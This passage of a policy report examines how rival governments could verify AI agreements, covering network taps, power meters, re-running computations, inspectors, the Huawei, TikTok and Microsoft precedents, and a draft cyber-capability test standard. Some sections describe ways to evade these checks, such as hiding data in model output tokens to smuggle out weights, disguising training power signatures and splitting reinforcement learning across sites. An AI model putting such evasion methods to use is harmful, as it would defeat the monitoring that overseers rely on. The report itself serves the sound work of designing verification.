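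The main remaining leak is through the model's answers. When the checking cluster tolerates small rounding differences, an operator can hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token, a word or piece of a word. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the operator could smuggle out 40 million bits a second, enough to extract a stolen or secretly trained one-terabyte model in 2.3 days. This is the worst case, in which the operator controls every answer and runs all its chips at full capacity. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

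The tap also works only if data has no other way out of the building, so someone would have to check for radio transmitters, signals on the power lines and people carrying disks. A tap on the outside connection makes a secretly trained model hard to remove, but it does not stop the training. Detecting the training itself would take more taps on the links between chips, which reveal far more about the model.

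Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They have simulated part of the design but have not tested the whole device. In principle it would work with American or Chinese chips, because both use ordinary network cables at the edge of the data center.

### Inspectors and agreed limits

Inspectors can check things that remote equipment cannot, such as whether the building contains the declared number of chips, whether someone has broken a seal, and whether an extra cable runs through a wall. They can also visit without warning. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, including those of Baker's and Harack's groups, and found that seven relied on inspectors at the site.

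Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly confident about data centers that inspectors can enter. Inspectors could combine cameras, external sensors, chip features and the re-running of computations, and could have the power cut if they still had doubts. Undeclared data centers are the weak point. Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden site of that size, running at 40% of peak speed, would perform 10^26 operations in less than ten months. Epoch AI has traced only about 15% of the world's leading AI chips to specific data centers, although it can attribute most of the others to an owner.

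The confidence about declared sites in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* depends on large assumptions. The paper leaves out legal and political objections and assumes that leaders strongly want an agreement. If they don't, governments may never admit inspectors. An inspector can memorise the layout, the cooling system and the security arrangements, all of which would help a saboteur. In China, a count of Nvidia chips could also expose smuggling.

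Nuclear inspections show that these objections can sometimes be overcome. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and the United States and China both let it inspect some of their civilian nuclear sites under voluntary agreements. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which of the Agency's tools could be adapted to AI. But while an inspector can weigh uranium and seal it in a container, the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions and to train a model on the same day. Occasional visits would prove little unless sensors covered the time between them.

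The Open Skies Treaty offers a way to limit what an inspector learns. The treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, allowed members to fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory but limited the cameras to a resolution of about 30 centimetres. That was sharp enough to tell a tank from a truck, but too coarse to reveal many technical details. Bucknall and colleagues note that the observed country could inspect the aircraft and its sensors before the flight, or insist on supplying the aircraft itself. Russia and the United States, which already had spy satellites, accepted these rules for almost two decades.

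An AI agreement could limit a sensor in the same way. Kimpson and his co-authors used two power readings a second to detect most undisguised training in simulated data. But a much faster probe on a single chip can help identify which model is running. Two governments could agree on the slower rate, and each could open the other's meters before installation.

Good sensors did not keep the United States and Russia in the Open Skies Treaty. The United States left in November 2020, accusing Russia of illegally restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the border with Georgia. Russia denied breaking the treaty and left in December 2021, after failing to get guarantees that the remaining members would not pass information to the United States. The other members continued without them. A verification agreement on AI could end just as quickly, so neither government should give up anything it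 could not restore within the notice period.

### The methods compared

| | Protected chips | Re-running | External sensors | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it can prove | Which program and model ran on a protected machine | That sampled records are genuine | That activity and traffic fit the declaration | That chips, cables and seals are where they should be |
| What it may leak | Agreed results, and more if someone breaks the protection | Models and user data, if the checking cluster is insecure | Timing, scale and type of work | Layout, chip numbers, security arrangements |
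| Whom each side must trust | The chip maker and the guards | Whoever controls the checking cluster | Whoever searches for other ways out | The inspectors and their escorts |
| Tried so far | By companies and safety institutes on real models | In small pilots | Power sensors in laboratories; the full network tap only as a design | By rivals for nuclear sites, by nobody for AI |
| American and Chinese chips | Shown on Nvidia GPUs with American processors; the trials described here used no Chinese accelerator | Either, if the checker has matching chips | Either in principle, though experiments mostly used Nvidia | Either |

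No single method is enough. Protected chips and re-running computations establish that declared work is genuine, while sensors and inspectors are used to look for undeclared work.

### A data center that claims not to train

Suppose state A announces that a data center with 100,000 H100s only serves finished models and trains none. Amodo lists this among the kinds of claims that verification might support. State B has inspectors, a power meter, a network tap and access to a checking cluster.

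| Evidence | What B would expect if A is truthful | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 100,000 chips, with fast links only inside groups large enough to serve a model | Somebody could add cables after the visit |
| Power meter | No regular rhythm of training | A could disguise the rhythm at some cost in speed |
| Network tap | A steady exchange of short questions and answers with many users | Answers can carry hidden data |
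| Re-running | 3,200 sampled answers match the declared models | The sample excludes anything A did not declare |
| Accounting | The declared answers would occupy nearly all the chips | The estimate may be several percent out |

If B can account for 95% of the data center's capacity, the other 5% equals 5,000 chips, which at 40% of peak speed would need 58 days to perform 10^25 operations and about 19 months to perform 10^26. B could therefore be fairly sure that the data center had not secretly trained one of the largest models in the last few months, but it could not rule out a smaller one. A could make its claim more convincing by removing the fast cables between groups of chips, because B can check that the cables are gone more easily than it can check whether A intends to use them.

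The wording of the claim leaves a larger gap, because reinforcement learning can consist mostly of inference. A could have a model attempt tasks at this site, then send the attempts to another data center and adjust the model there. The sensors would detect no training at the first site. B should ask for a stronger promise, such as one that the site sends no large volume of output to A's own developers. The tap could help check this if it also recorded where the traffic went.

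B would also have to deal with false alarms. If a power monitor averaged one false alarm per site every thousand days, and B watched 50 sites, it would get about 18 a year. If B publicly denounced A each time, it would soon lose credibility. Even one wrongful accusation could lead A to expel the inspectors and begin the training it had postponed, leaving B without its sensors when it needed them most. Shutting down the site for a week during an investigation would also cost A $34 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour.

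But B cannot take months over each alarm, because the whole cluster could perform 10^26 operations in only 29 days. A sensible procedure would be for B to question A confidentially and request a larger sample of records from the suspicious period, then carry out an inspection within a week or so. B would make a formal accusation only if different kinds of evidence supported it or if A refused access. A refusal would not prove that A had cheated, since A might be protecting an unrelated secret. The agreement could therefore treat refusal itself as a violation, so that B would not have to claim to know what happened inside.

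### Who hosts the checking equipment

The taps and meters have to be at the data center, but the checking cluster could be almost anywhere. Whoever controls the building that houses the cluster has the best opportunity to tamper with it.

| Host | Advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The inspected state | Models and user data never leave the country | It could open the machines and forge the results |
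| The rival | It can trust the results | It could copy the models and read the data |
| A neutral country | Neither rival controls the building alone | Secrets travel abroad, and both rivals may spy on or pressure the host |

If the inspected state hosts the checking cluster, the rival could station guards around it and examine the hardware before installation, much as an Open Skies member could examine an aircraft. That might work for a single small room. Having the rival host the cluster is the least plausible arrangement, because a government willing to send its most valuable models to its main competitor would hardly need these methods.

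Harack favours a neutral data center that both sides oversee. The inspected state would keep its records at home and hand over only their hashes until the inspector selected a sample. The state would then bring that sample to the neutral site, where agreed software would run the checks and release only the result. The inspector's tests would also stay secret, which matters when the tests themselves contain dangerous knowledge, as a test of what a model knows about biological weapons might.

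The neutral site would still need chips that both sides accept. To re-run work from both countries, it would probably need American and Chinese accelerators, and each government would be suspicious of the other's chips. Cankaya and colleagues' approach could also help here, because taps and splitters can restrict what an untrusted machine sends out. American export controls could also limit the choice of country. Singapore's safety institute has experience from the Gemini test, but a checking cluster there would need advanced American chips, which Washington could delay or block.

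A neutral site is the best of the three options for commercial models, because a sample can be small and a developer might accept a modest risk of exposure. Neither government is likely to accept a foreign host for its military models. The two governments could start with a public model from each country and invite specialists from both sides to try to steal a model or forge a result.

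## Three earlier arrangements for sharing systems with a rival's companies

No government has inspected a rival's AI systems, but governments and companies have tried similar arrangements with other technology. Britain spent a decade examining the source code of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. TikTok, whose parent company ByteDance is Chinese, offered to keep its American users' data with Oracle, an American company, and let Oracle inspect its code. Microsoft gave Chinese security firms early notice of flaws in its software.

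### The Huawei centre in Banbury

Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement with the British government, which wanted to manage the risk of having Huawei equipment in the national phone and broadband networks. The company owned the centre and agreed its annual budget. To keep Huawei from controlling the results, the government required the staff to hold the same security clearance as intelligence officers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, approved the list of products they examined, and the accountants Ernst & Young audited their independence every year. From 2014 an oversight board supervised the work, with the head of the NCSC as chair and a senior Huawei executive as deputy.

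The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2019, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). That year they completed 42 evaluations of single products and four of phone companies' wider systems. They normally reported a flaw to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time, but in 2019 they withheld the full details of a nationally significant flaw from Huawei while British phone companies protected their networks.

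Reading source code is useful only if the same code runs in the network. Programmers write source code as text, which other software turns into the machine instructions that ship with the equipment. The inspectors tried to show that Huawei's source code produced exactly the software in the shipped product, a check called binary equivalence. Their first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei's head office had been sending them only part of the code. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and seems to have supplied it from 2017. By the end of 2019, nine years after the centre opened, the inspectors had matched eight versions of the software, and each match still required a special project. Huawei also supplied five versions of one 5G base station to four British operators, which multiplied the work.

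The oversight board's confidence fell as the inspectors learned more. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 1st Annual Report*, covering 2014–15, concluded that the centre's work had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. In 2018 the board could give "only limited assurance" of this, and the next year it found no material progress.

Most of the defects were basic, such as default passwords and memory errors that an attacker could exploit. In one serious case, Huawei's repair added a command that switched off other protections. The NCSC suspected that some developers were hiding bad code instead of fixing it. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better software engineering, but the NCSC saw no credible plan for the money.

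Huawei was much better at fixing particular faults when told to. Many of its circuit boards ran an old operating system that was about to lose mainstream support. Huawei and the phone companies updated or replaced 17% of the affected boards by the end of 2019 and another 35% in 2020, during the pandemic. Huawei also fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported in 2020. But new problems kept appearing, and the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) concluded that overall quality had not improved.

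In April 2019 Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, claimed that the board's latest report confirmed that Huawei's equipment had no backdoors (Huawei, 2019). The inspectors' evidence could not support this, because at the time they had matched the source code to the shipped software for only one product. The NCSC said in 2020 that it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects, but that judgment covers only the defects the inspectors found and does not rule out a hidden function they missed. Nvidia faced the same difficulty when China asked it to prove that its H20 chip had no backdoor.

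### How American sanctions undid the British inspections

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its export blacklist, the Entity List, and later added Huawei UK. Because the centre belonged to Huawei UK, the sanctions also covered the inspectors and delayed some of the centre's tools and equipment.

A year later the United States extended its controls to items that Huawei designed or made with American technology anywhere in the world. The NCSC concluded that Huawei could no longer send affected equipment or designs to Banbury. While that lasted, the agency judged the British strategy for managing the risk "not viable". The sanctions targeted Huawei's chip supply, but they also kept an ally's inspectors from examining the affected equipment and designs.

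Huawei and the NCSC solved the legal problem in November 2020 by moving the centre into a separate company not on the blacklist. The products were a harder problem. Huawei would have to redesign its equipment around other companies' chips, or build chips without American tools, a job the NCSC thought would normally take decades. The inspectors would then have to examine unfamiliar hardware, and the tools used to make it, with a team that was already difficult to recruit.

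In January 2020 the British government decided to limit Huawei's role but let it stay. In July it banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and announced that phone companies would have to remove all of it by the end of 2027. It made this binding in October 2022 with orders to 35 operators, according to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022).

The UK government officially justified its decision by citing both the sanctions and its distrust of China. The first reason in its *Draft Designation Notice under section 105Z8 of the Communications Act 2003* is that Huawei is controlled from China, whose government and associates have carried out cyberattacks on Britain. Huawei's British spokesman called the 2020 decision disappointing and predicted slower networks and higher bills, according to Telecoms Tech News (2020). The minister responsible, Oliver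 Dowden, accepted that the decision would delay 5G by a year. Huawei's British turnover fell from £1.26 billion in 2019 to £188 million in 2024, according to BusinessCloud. The government has since closed the oversight board and replaced it with internal supervision, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

The British government had always considered Huawei a higher risk and had set up the centre for that reason, so distrust of the owner does not explain the timing. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that managing the risk was still the right approach and that the sanctions had changed the circumstances. This is persuasive for July 2020, but the inspectors had already been reporting for two years that they could give only limited assurance, which would have made it hard for ministers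 to defend the arrangement against American pressure.

### TikTok's offer to Washington

The US government worried that Beijing could use TikTok to collect data on millions of Americans and secretly manipulate what they saw. TikTok tried to address these concerns with a plan called Project Texas. The case record at the US Supreme Court (2024) includes a redacted draft, dated 23 August 2022, of the proposed National Security Agreement.

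Under the plan, a separate American subsidiary, overseen by directors the US government had approved, would control American users' data. Oracle would store the data on its cloud and inspect TikTok's source code. It would also build the app from the inspected code and deliver it to the app stores, avoiding the mismatch that troubled the Huawei inspectors for years. If TikTok broke the agreement, the government could have the service suspended. TikTok put much of the plan into practice without a signed agreement, and said it had spent more than $2 billion on it.

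Officials objected that some data would still go to China and that ByteDance's managers would keep influence over the American business. They also doubted that anyone could check the software. In its petition to the court, TikTok described "millions of lines" of code, according to CBS News. The government said there were 2 billion and that Oracle expected a first review to take three years. The two sides may have been counting different things. If the larger figure is right, one person reading 300 lines an hour for 1,600 hours a year would need over 4,000 years to finish. Oracle could scan most of the code automatically, as the Huawei inspectors did, but TikTok's developers would keep changing it in the meantime.

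The government also said it could not trust ByteDance to comply in good faith. It had some grounds for this, because ByteDance admitted in December 2022 that employees had obtained American journalists' data while looking for the source of leaks. The fear of manipulation was less well supported, since the government acknowledged having no specific intelligence that China had forced TikTok to manipulate content in the United States.

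In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. ByteDance challenged the law, and the US Department of Justice (2024) defended it by arguing that the draft agreement was inadequate. The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, upheld the law in December. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, Judge Ginsburg wrote that officials had held dozens of meetings and considered scores of drafts over more than two years, and that the court should respect their assessment. The court deferred to the government's view of the risk and did not test whether Oracle's inspections would have worked.

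The Supreme Court also upheld the law, in January 2025, but President Trump repeatedly postponed its enforcement while he sought a sale. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over data and security for the American app. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just under the law's 20% limit. ByteDance licenses its recommendation algorithm to the venture, which is to retrain it on American users' data. Licensing the algorithm avoided a sale, which China had vowed to block. ByteDance also kept the American advertising and shopping businesses.

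Under the settlement, Oracle still stores the data and checks the code, as it did under Project Texas, but ByteDance no longer has a controlling stake. The US government evidently thought inspection could work under an owner it trusted more. However, Oracle is less independent than before because it now owns part of the business it inspects.

### Microsoft's early warnings

Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given security firms technical details of flaws in Microsoft's products before the company publishes a fix, so that the firms can prepare defences for their customers. Some firms also received proof-of-concept code, a working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, which is just as useful to an attacker.

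About a dozen Chinese firms belonged to the programme, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*. Members sign a contract that forbids them to take part in attacks, and Microsoft can expel those that break it. In 2012 it expelled the Chinese firm Hangzhou DPTech and publicly blamed it for leaking information, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. Chinese firms stayed in the programme for another 13 years.

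At a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025, a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated a serious flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. Microsoft prepared a fix and briefed members of the programme. Attackers began probing SharePoint servers on 7 July, hours after some members had received details and before Microsoft had released the fix, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*. The attacks compromised over 100 servers, including some at government agencies, universities and energy firms.

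Microsoft attributed the attacks to groups linked to China. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that China opposes hacking and objected to what it called smears. Microsoft also investigated whether a member had leaked the details, but it has not publicly named a leaker. The timing is suspicious but does not prove that a member leaked them, because the contest's organisers had known about the flaw since May and someone else could have found it independently.

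Microsoft restricted the programme anyway. Since July 2025, the restrictions have covered members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, including China, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Instead of proof-of-concept code, these members now get a general written description when Microsoft publishes the repair, so they lose their head start.

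Microsoft did not have to prove a leak to justify this rule, because even an honest firm that keeps to its contract as far as the law allows can be required to give its government information that hackers could use. The rule also penalizes firms that never leaked anything, and their Chinese customers may get protection later. A contract between companies could not resolve the conflict with the reporting law, because neither Microsoft nor its Chinese partners could change that law.

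### Did inspection fail, or did distrust overtake it?

| | Huawei's centre | TikTok and Oracle | Microsoft's programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Source code and equipment | Source code and American users' data | Early details of flaws, sometimes with attack code |
| Independence of the inspector | Huawei owned the centre, but the NCSC directed its work and vetted its staff | TikTok was Oracle's customer; Oracle is now a part-owner | No inspector; members signed a contract |
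| Checking at scale | Eight matched software versions after nine years | Three years for a first review, by the government's account | Microsoft could not see what members did with the details |
| Established | Persistently poor engineering | Employees misused journalists' data | One firm leaked in 2012 |
| Suspected | That China could exploit the equipment | That China could manipulate what users see | That a member leaked in 2025 |
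| What changed | Sanctions cut off the inspectors, and Britain ordered removal from 5G | Congress forced a change of ownership | Microsoft withdrew early access |

The Huawei inspections were good at finding faults but less successful at making Huawei write better software, and they could never show that the equipment was free of hidden functions. A political decision in another country then made the remaining work much harder. In TikTok's case, distrust came first, and the full plan never ran under government supervision, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. Microsoft's arrangement relied on promises, with no inspections, and suspicion was enough to end it.

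Money and independence caused fewer problems than Huawei's ownership of the centre might suggest. The auditors found only minor lapses. In 2019, for example, Huawei saw three reports, all about low-impact issues, before the NCSC or the phone companies did. Huawei's control over supplies was a bigger weakness. Of the nine pieces of hardware that the inspectors requested in 2020, Huawei delivered six late, though the board found that this had not affected the inspectors' work.

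The oversight board also had no power to act on its findings or to tell phone companies what to buy. It gave only limited assurance in three consecutive annual reports, but no agreed consequence followed. An AI agreement could set consequences in advance, such as requiring a developer to delay a release if inspectors can't confirm that it is the model they tested.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

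Matching the inspected version to the one in use should be much easier for an AI model than it was for Huawei's software. Protected chips can attest which model a machine has loaded, so inspectors would not need to rebuild it from source code. The number of models is also manageable. If 12 developers each released four important models a year, inspectors would have 48 to evaluate, about the number of evaluations the Huawei centre completed in 2019 with 39 staff.

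Inspectors would find it harder to understand the model they had matched. A trained engineer can read source code and recognise a default password, but nobody can read billions of parameters and see what a model will do. Inspectors would depend on tests, and passing a test doesn't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The centre's experience with backdoors suggests that a developer might then announce that inspectors had proved its model safe when they had only failed to find a problem.

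Microsoft's programme is a closer guide to sharing weaknesses in AI models, such as a way to bypass a model's safeguards. A software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once customers install the repair. But a bypass may work on several companies' models, and a developer can't repair downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Rivals should therefore share less at first than Microsoft did. They could reasonably start with Microsoft's present rule for Chinese firms, which is to give them a general description of a flaw when the repair is ready.

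The bargaining position is also different, because Huawei and TikTok accepted foreign inspectors in order to do business in the inspectors' countries. American and Chinese developers would mostly be opening up models that they build and run at home, and neither government could make access a condition of entering its market. Inspection would also have to be mutual, which neither Britain nor the United States offered Huawei or TikTok. The agreement would have to exempt the inspectors' equipment from export controls and blacklists from the start. Britain had to create a new company for this purpose after sanctions had disrupted the work.

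In all three cases, the side that lost confidence could end the arrangement. Britain could buy equipment from Nokia or Ericsson, Congress could force a sale, and Microsoft could stop sending attack code. Neither Washington nor Beijing can remove a dangerous model from a data center in the other's country. "Limited assurance" was a poor result for Britain because it could replace Huawei's equipment, but a government that can't avoid its rival's AI would be better off with limited assurance than with none.

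## Setting common safety standards and tests

The board that oversaw Huawei's British inspections reported poor software year after year, but no agreed consequence followed. A standard can set out in advance what testers will examine, which results are unacceptable and what happens after an unacceptable result. American and Chinese developers could each apply the same standard at home without letting in the other side's inspectors.

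### The parts of a usable standard

A usable safety standard has to specify which models it covers, which dangerous abilities developers must test for and how, what result makes a model too dangerous, what evidence developers must keep, and what they must do with a model that fails. Two governments could agree that developers should test powerful models for dangerous abilities without having settled any of these details.

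Defining the system to be tested is difficult because a model that can only answer questions is less dangerous than the same model with a web browser and permission to run programs. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, points out in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results become more variable as testers move from a model to a complete system, and from one system to several working together. A standard for the model alone may not cover the product people use, but extending it to the whole product means specifying many more conditions.

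### A draft for cyber capability

Hacking is a good subject for a first shared standard because both countries suffer from it and testers can usually tell whether a model got into a computer. The United States also has its own method to contribute. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced American models.

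A version for both countries might look like this:

| Part | Draft | What the two sides would share | What each would withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| System covered | Any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the software tools its customers will get; a new test after each major update | The definition | Names of unreleased models |
| Risk | The model breaks into a defended company network from start to finish without expert help | The description | Unpublished software flaws |
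| Test | 50 simulated networks, ten attempts at each, safeguards off, a fixed limit on working time | Settings, scoring program, a few retired networks | The 50 networks in use |
| Threshold | Success in 20% of attempts | The figure and the formula for the margin of error | Nothing |
| Evidence | A full log of each attempt and the exact model version, signed by the tester | The format | Logs and scores |
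| Action on failure | No release of the parameters; API access for vetted security specialists only, until a second test shows that the safeguards work | The list of measures | Customers' names, details of the safeguards |

A model fails this test by being good at hacking. The 20% threshold is arbitrary, and the two governments would have to negotiate it, but any threshold needs a margin of error. If a model tends to break into a given network either every time or never, ten attempts provide little more information than one, so the effective sample size is 50 networks. A model that scored 20% would have a margin of about 11 percentage points either way. To be reasonably confident that a model's true success rate was below 20%, a tester would need a score of about 11% or less. With 200 networks, a score of 15% would be enough. Developers of borderline models would therefore want a larger test,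 although specialists would have to build the extra networks.

The networks have to stay secret, like other test material, because developers could train on them and hackers could learn from them. American testers already withhold test material. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the company Scale AI wrote 600 chemistry questions with the US safety institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and kept them from developers. NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, runs a programme in which outside experts supply test data and developers supply models. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, the experts learn how leading models performed and the developers learn their own scores, but no developer can train on the data.

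Washington and Beijing could each build 50 test networks on the same pattern, but one set might be much harder to break into than the other. To compare the sets, each country could test the same open-weight models, perhaps one American and one Chinese, and share only those scores. If a model succeeded in 12% of attempts on the American networks and 24% on the Chinese ones, a 20% threshold would be easier to reach in China, and the two countries could adjust it. But if no open-weight model can break into the hardest networks, the scores won't show which country's are harder.

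The scores of unreleased models are more sensitive, because a rival could learn from them how useful a model might be for attacking that rival. If both sides withhold them, neither can check that the other restricted a model that failed. Each country would then pursue the agreed goal separately, which Bucknall and colleagues call coordination. They consider shared protocols a relatively suitable area for rivals to work on, but warn that evaluations of chemical, biological or nuclear dangers can expose national security information. A protected machine like the one that tested Google's model could eventually let one side run its secret networks on the other's secret model, if both trusted the hardware.

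Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from a test beyond its specific setting. The draft therefore asks developers to keep complete logs, so that investigators can re-examine a model that passed its tests and later caused harm.

### How cloud platforms spread a standard

Private companies can spread a standard without a treaty. In 2004, Visa, Mastercard and other card companies agreed on common security rules for handling card data, and they used their contracts with banks to extend the rules to shops around the world. A shop that ignores them risks fines or losing the ability to take cards. A cloud company could similarly use its contracts to require any customer training a model above the size threshold to run the cyber test and keep the log.

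Cloud companies also run catalogues of other developers' models, and can set conditions for listing one. When Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 to its catalogue in January 2025, it said it had first put the model through safety evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. An American company thus applied its own safety checks to a Chinese model without an agreement between the two governments. Anyone can download R1's weights, so the checks affected only the copy Microsoft hosted.

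Security certificates influence providers because buyers require them. US government agencies generally can't use a cloud service until it passes a common security review called FedRAMP, so providers that want government business adapt their systems to it. China grades the security of computer networks under a separate national scheme. Either government could add an AI test to its scheme, which would give cloud providers a commercial reason to ask AI developers for the results.

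Default settings can apply a safety standard even to customers who have never heard of it. For example, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models filters violent, hateful and sexual content unless the customer gets permission to change the filters. Most customers keep the defaults, so one engineering decision at a large provider can affect more users than a policy document.

Cloud providers' terms give their home governments a great deal of influence. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and a developer in Jakarta that depends on one of them has to accept terms it had no part in writing. The US government can also change those terms overnight, as it did when it ordered Anthropic to shut out foreign nationals in June 2026.

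A rival power's best defence against the rules of a foreign platform is to build its own. After Visa and Mastercard cut off several Russian banks in 2014 because of American sanctions, Russia created a domestic payment system and its own card, Mir. When both companies left in 2022, Russia no longer needed them for domestic payments, so cards continued to work inside the country, although Russians could no longer use their Visa and Mastercard cards abroad.

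China is further along this path in AI than Russia was in payments in 2014. According to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), Nvidia said in its annual report that by the end of its 2026 financial year it had effectively been shut out of China's data center market, which had helped competitors build larger communities of customers and programmers. In July Huawei presented the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links many Huawei chips to train large models. Chinese cloud companies can therefore set their own conditions, and foreign customers who dislike American terms can rent from them or download a Chinese open-weight model.

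If each country's platforms required a different test, a developer selling in both markets would have to pass both tests. A developer selling in neither could avoid them. With a common method, a developer selling in both markets would need only one test, provided each country's platforms accepted reports from approved laboratories in the other. Laboratories already do something similar for ordinary products under an international accreditation arrangement that includes American and Chinese bodies. Nobody has extended the arrangement to tests for dangerous capabilities in AI models, where a false report could do much more damage than one about a household appliance.

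### Where governments and companies write the rules

| Forum | Members | Does China take part? | Authority | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | National standards bodies | Yes, as does the United States | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires a standard | Definitions, risk management, rules for running AI projects |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Nine countries' institutes and the EU | No | None over developers | Joint tests, advice on testing |
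| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 20 companies | Through Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI | Voluntary promises | Each company's own safety framework |
| AI Safety Commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance | 17 Chinese companies at the launch | Yes, Chinese companies only | Voluntary promises | Undertakings on testing, data and transparency |
| Chinese national standards | Chinese officials, companies and researchers | Yes | Regulators use them to assess public AI services | Detailed tests, mostly of content |
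| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries | Yes, as host | Still to be seen | An agreement on aims |

Only the first of these, SC 42, brings together the official standards bodies of both rivals. It is the AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two organisations that write most international technical standards. The American standards institute provides its secretariat, and when the committee first met, in Beijing in April 2018, its chairman worked for Huawei. A draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it. A standard typically takes about three years, which is a long time in AI. SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, and auditors can certify compliance. It contains no test of whether a model can hack a network and no threshold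 for stopping a release.

American sanctions nearly disrupted this kind of work too. After the United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019, American engineers were unsure whether they could legally discuss technology at meetings that Huawei attended. In 2020 the Commerce Department allowed companies to share some less sensitive technology with Huawei for writing standards, and in 2022 it extended the permission to other blacklisted organisations.

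In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, companies promised to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep the risk below it. But each company chooses its own level and tests. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign. They joined the Chinese commitments of December 2024, which include red teaming before release but no promise to define a point at which a company would stop.

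China's national standards set the firmest numerical thresholds. In 2024 China issued rules for public chatbots, which it turned into a national standard the next year. The rules called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers had to be acceptable, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of the harmless ones. Many of the questions concern politics and other content that Chinese law forbids, so an American developer could copy the test's structure but would reject much of its subject matter.

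The safety institutes' network, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, finished its first guide to good testing practice in July 2026. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Chinese research organisations launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025, but it does not belong to the network.

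Beijing is building its own forum instead. It proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*), and the founding members signed the agreement a year later. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among them, and there is no sign that the United States joined. The agreement promises to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but that is an aim, not yet a standard. China also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, according to InfoCom. This training may spread Chinese methods faster than the organisation's meetings, because engineers tend to keep using the tools they learned on.

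The United States has its own group of partners. On 15 November 2026 it signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains with Britain, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* (2026). None of the Chinese organisation's founders that Xinhua names signed it. Countries in neither group may end up choosing a safety standard based on whose chips and cloud services they buy.

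### What happened when institutes tested together

The network has published three joint exercises. No exercise included both the United States and China, and China took part in none of them.

| | Pilot, late 2024 | Languages, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore, United Kingdom |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models as agents in the fraud and data-leak tests |
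| Languages | English, plus 14 others in one test | Ten, including Mandarin and Cantonese | Nine, including Mandarin |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading, general knowledge | Harmful requests; hacking | Fraud and data leaks; hacking |
| Tools | Inspect and Moonshot | Moonshot for harmful requests, Inspect for hacking | Moonshot for fraud and data leaks |
| United States | Led and ran tests | Helped analyse the hacking tests | Not among the listed participants |

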